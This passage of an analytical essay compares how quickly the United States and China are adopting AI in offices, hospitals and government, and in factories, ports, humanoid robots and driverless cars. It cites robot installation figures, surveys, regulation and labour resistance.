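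Law could slow American adoption further. Six in ten small businesses worry that differing state laws on privacy and AI will raise their legal costs, according to a Chamber of Commerce survey in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Hospitals and law firms can also be sued over AI's mistakes. Yet health care and social assistance organisations use AI slightly more than the average American employer. They can adopt a note-drafting tool with little risk, but letting AI diagnose patients on its own would require changes to regulation and insurance.

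Chinese hospitals have sometimes moved faster. By early March 2025, less than two months after DeepSeek released R1, at least 300 of them had started using its models. A commentary in the medical journal JAMA asked whether this was too fast. Local governments adopted DeepSeek quickly too. In Liaoning province, an AI agent now sorts requests to a public hotline with over 90% accuracy and has cut response times by 30%. The Chinese state can tell its hospitals, banks and ministries to adopt AI, but it can't ensure that they use it well, and officials who have to show progress may buy a system that their staff ignore.

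Censorship is probably a smaller obstacle to office use of AI in China than it seems. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must register them and keep them from producing forbidden political content. By June 2026, regulators had accepted 924 services and registered another 573 applications or features. But the rules for generative AI don't apply to a company that uses a model only internally, so an insurer can automate claims processing without registering the model. Censorship matters more for media, education and customer service.

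Job losses could slow AI adoption in both countries. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, so a strong reaction may not have begun yet. If AI started replacing office workers in large numbers, American voters could demand restrictions. China's government doesn't have to win elections, but it fears unrest and already has trouble finding jobs for graduates. In a case that Beijing officials publicised in 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company couldn't dismiss a worker simply because AI had taken over his job.

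The United States will probably adopt AI for office work faster than China. This is fairly likely for private companies, because American firms spend far more on AI and already use the software it fits into. It is much less certain for hospitals and government offices, where an order from the Chinese government could bring about in months changes that Americans might spend years negotiating.

### Factories and other physical work

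The robot figures are easier to compare because the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts the same kind of machine in both countries. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than the year before. The United States installed almost 38,500, up 12%. At that growth rate, the United States would take almost 20 years to reach China's 2025 figure.

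China also has many more factory workers than the United States and fewer robots per worker, with only 166 for every 10,000, according to The Robot Report. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's total at about 2 million robots, which implies roughly 120 million factory workers. China therefore installed about 30 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2025, about the same rate as the United States, which has a little under 13 million factory workers.

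China's larger total of robot installations matters for how much it can produce, including in a war. The equal rate per worker suggests that a typical Chinese factory isn't automating faster than an American one. But lower Chinese wages reduce the savings from each robot, so the equal rate also suggests that Chinese factories find robots cheaper or easier to adopt.

Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and use little or no AI. China's installations are good evidence that its firms can buy, install and repair machines in large numbers, but only indirect evidence that they would adopt AI quickly. The installations are also concentrated in a few industries, with 72% in electronics, vehicles, and metal and machinery, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation expects Chinese installations to grow by only 5–10%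 a year through 2029.

CNNIC reports that Chinese manufacturers use AI to design products, inspect quality and maintain equipment. Those uses mostly need cameras and software, which a factory can add without rebuilding. A robot that handles unfamiliar parts would require larger changes. It has to work safely near people, and the factory has to redesign the production line if the robot is to do more than replace one worker at one station.

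Chinese companies are also making humanoid robots, which could work in buildings designed for people. More than 140 companies released over 330 models in 2025. Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* (2026), citing China Daily, reports that yearly output should pass 100,000. That would still be less than a third of the number of industrial robots China installs each year. The number of models isn't a good measure of how much useful work the robots do. In November 2025 China's planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that many of the robots were very similar.

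The planning agency's warning points to a wider problem. Local officials compete to support whatever industry Beijing favours, which can produce factories without customers and robots that mostly appear at exhibitions. In 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. China has already built AI data centres that stood idle. If officials treat the AI Plus targets the same way, adoption figures could rise much faster than production. Some of the waste may still be useful, because robot makers gain experience and lower their costs even when many fail.

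Opposition from workers may slow the United States more than China. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and their new contract bans fully automated equipment. Several of China's largest ports already have highly automated terminals. Chinese workers sometimes resist too, as taxi drivers in Wuhan did in 2024 when Baidu's driverless cars began taking their passengers. But China's working-age population is shrinking, and automation is easier to defend in factories that can't find staff. The federation expects labour shortages to keep driving demand for robots.

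Neither country has a clear lead in driverless cars. By late 2025, Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China were each providing hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week. Accidents can make Chinese regulators more cautious. After a fatal crash in March 2025 involving a Xiaomi car with its driver-assistance system on, they restricted how carmakers could advertise and update such systems. American companies face expensive lawsuits, but they can often start in a state with permissive rules and expand from there.

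China probably takes less time to adopt AI in factories, ports and warehouses, because it has more suppliers, more people who know how to install machines, and less organised opposition. This is less certain than the judgement about American offices, because the best figures measure ordinary robots, and no comparable survey shows how many factories in each country control their robots with AI. For driving, construction and care of the elderly, where machines have to work among the public, the evidence doesn't favour either country.
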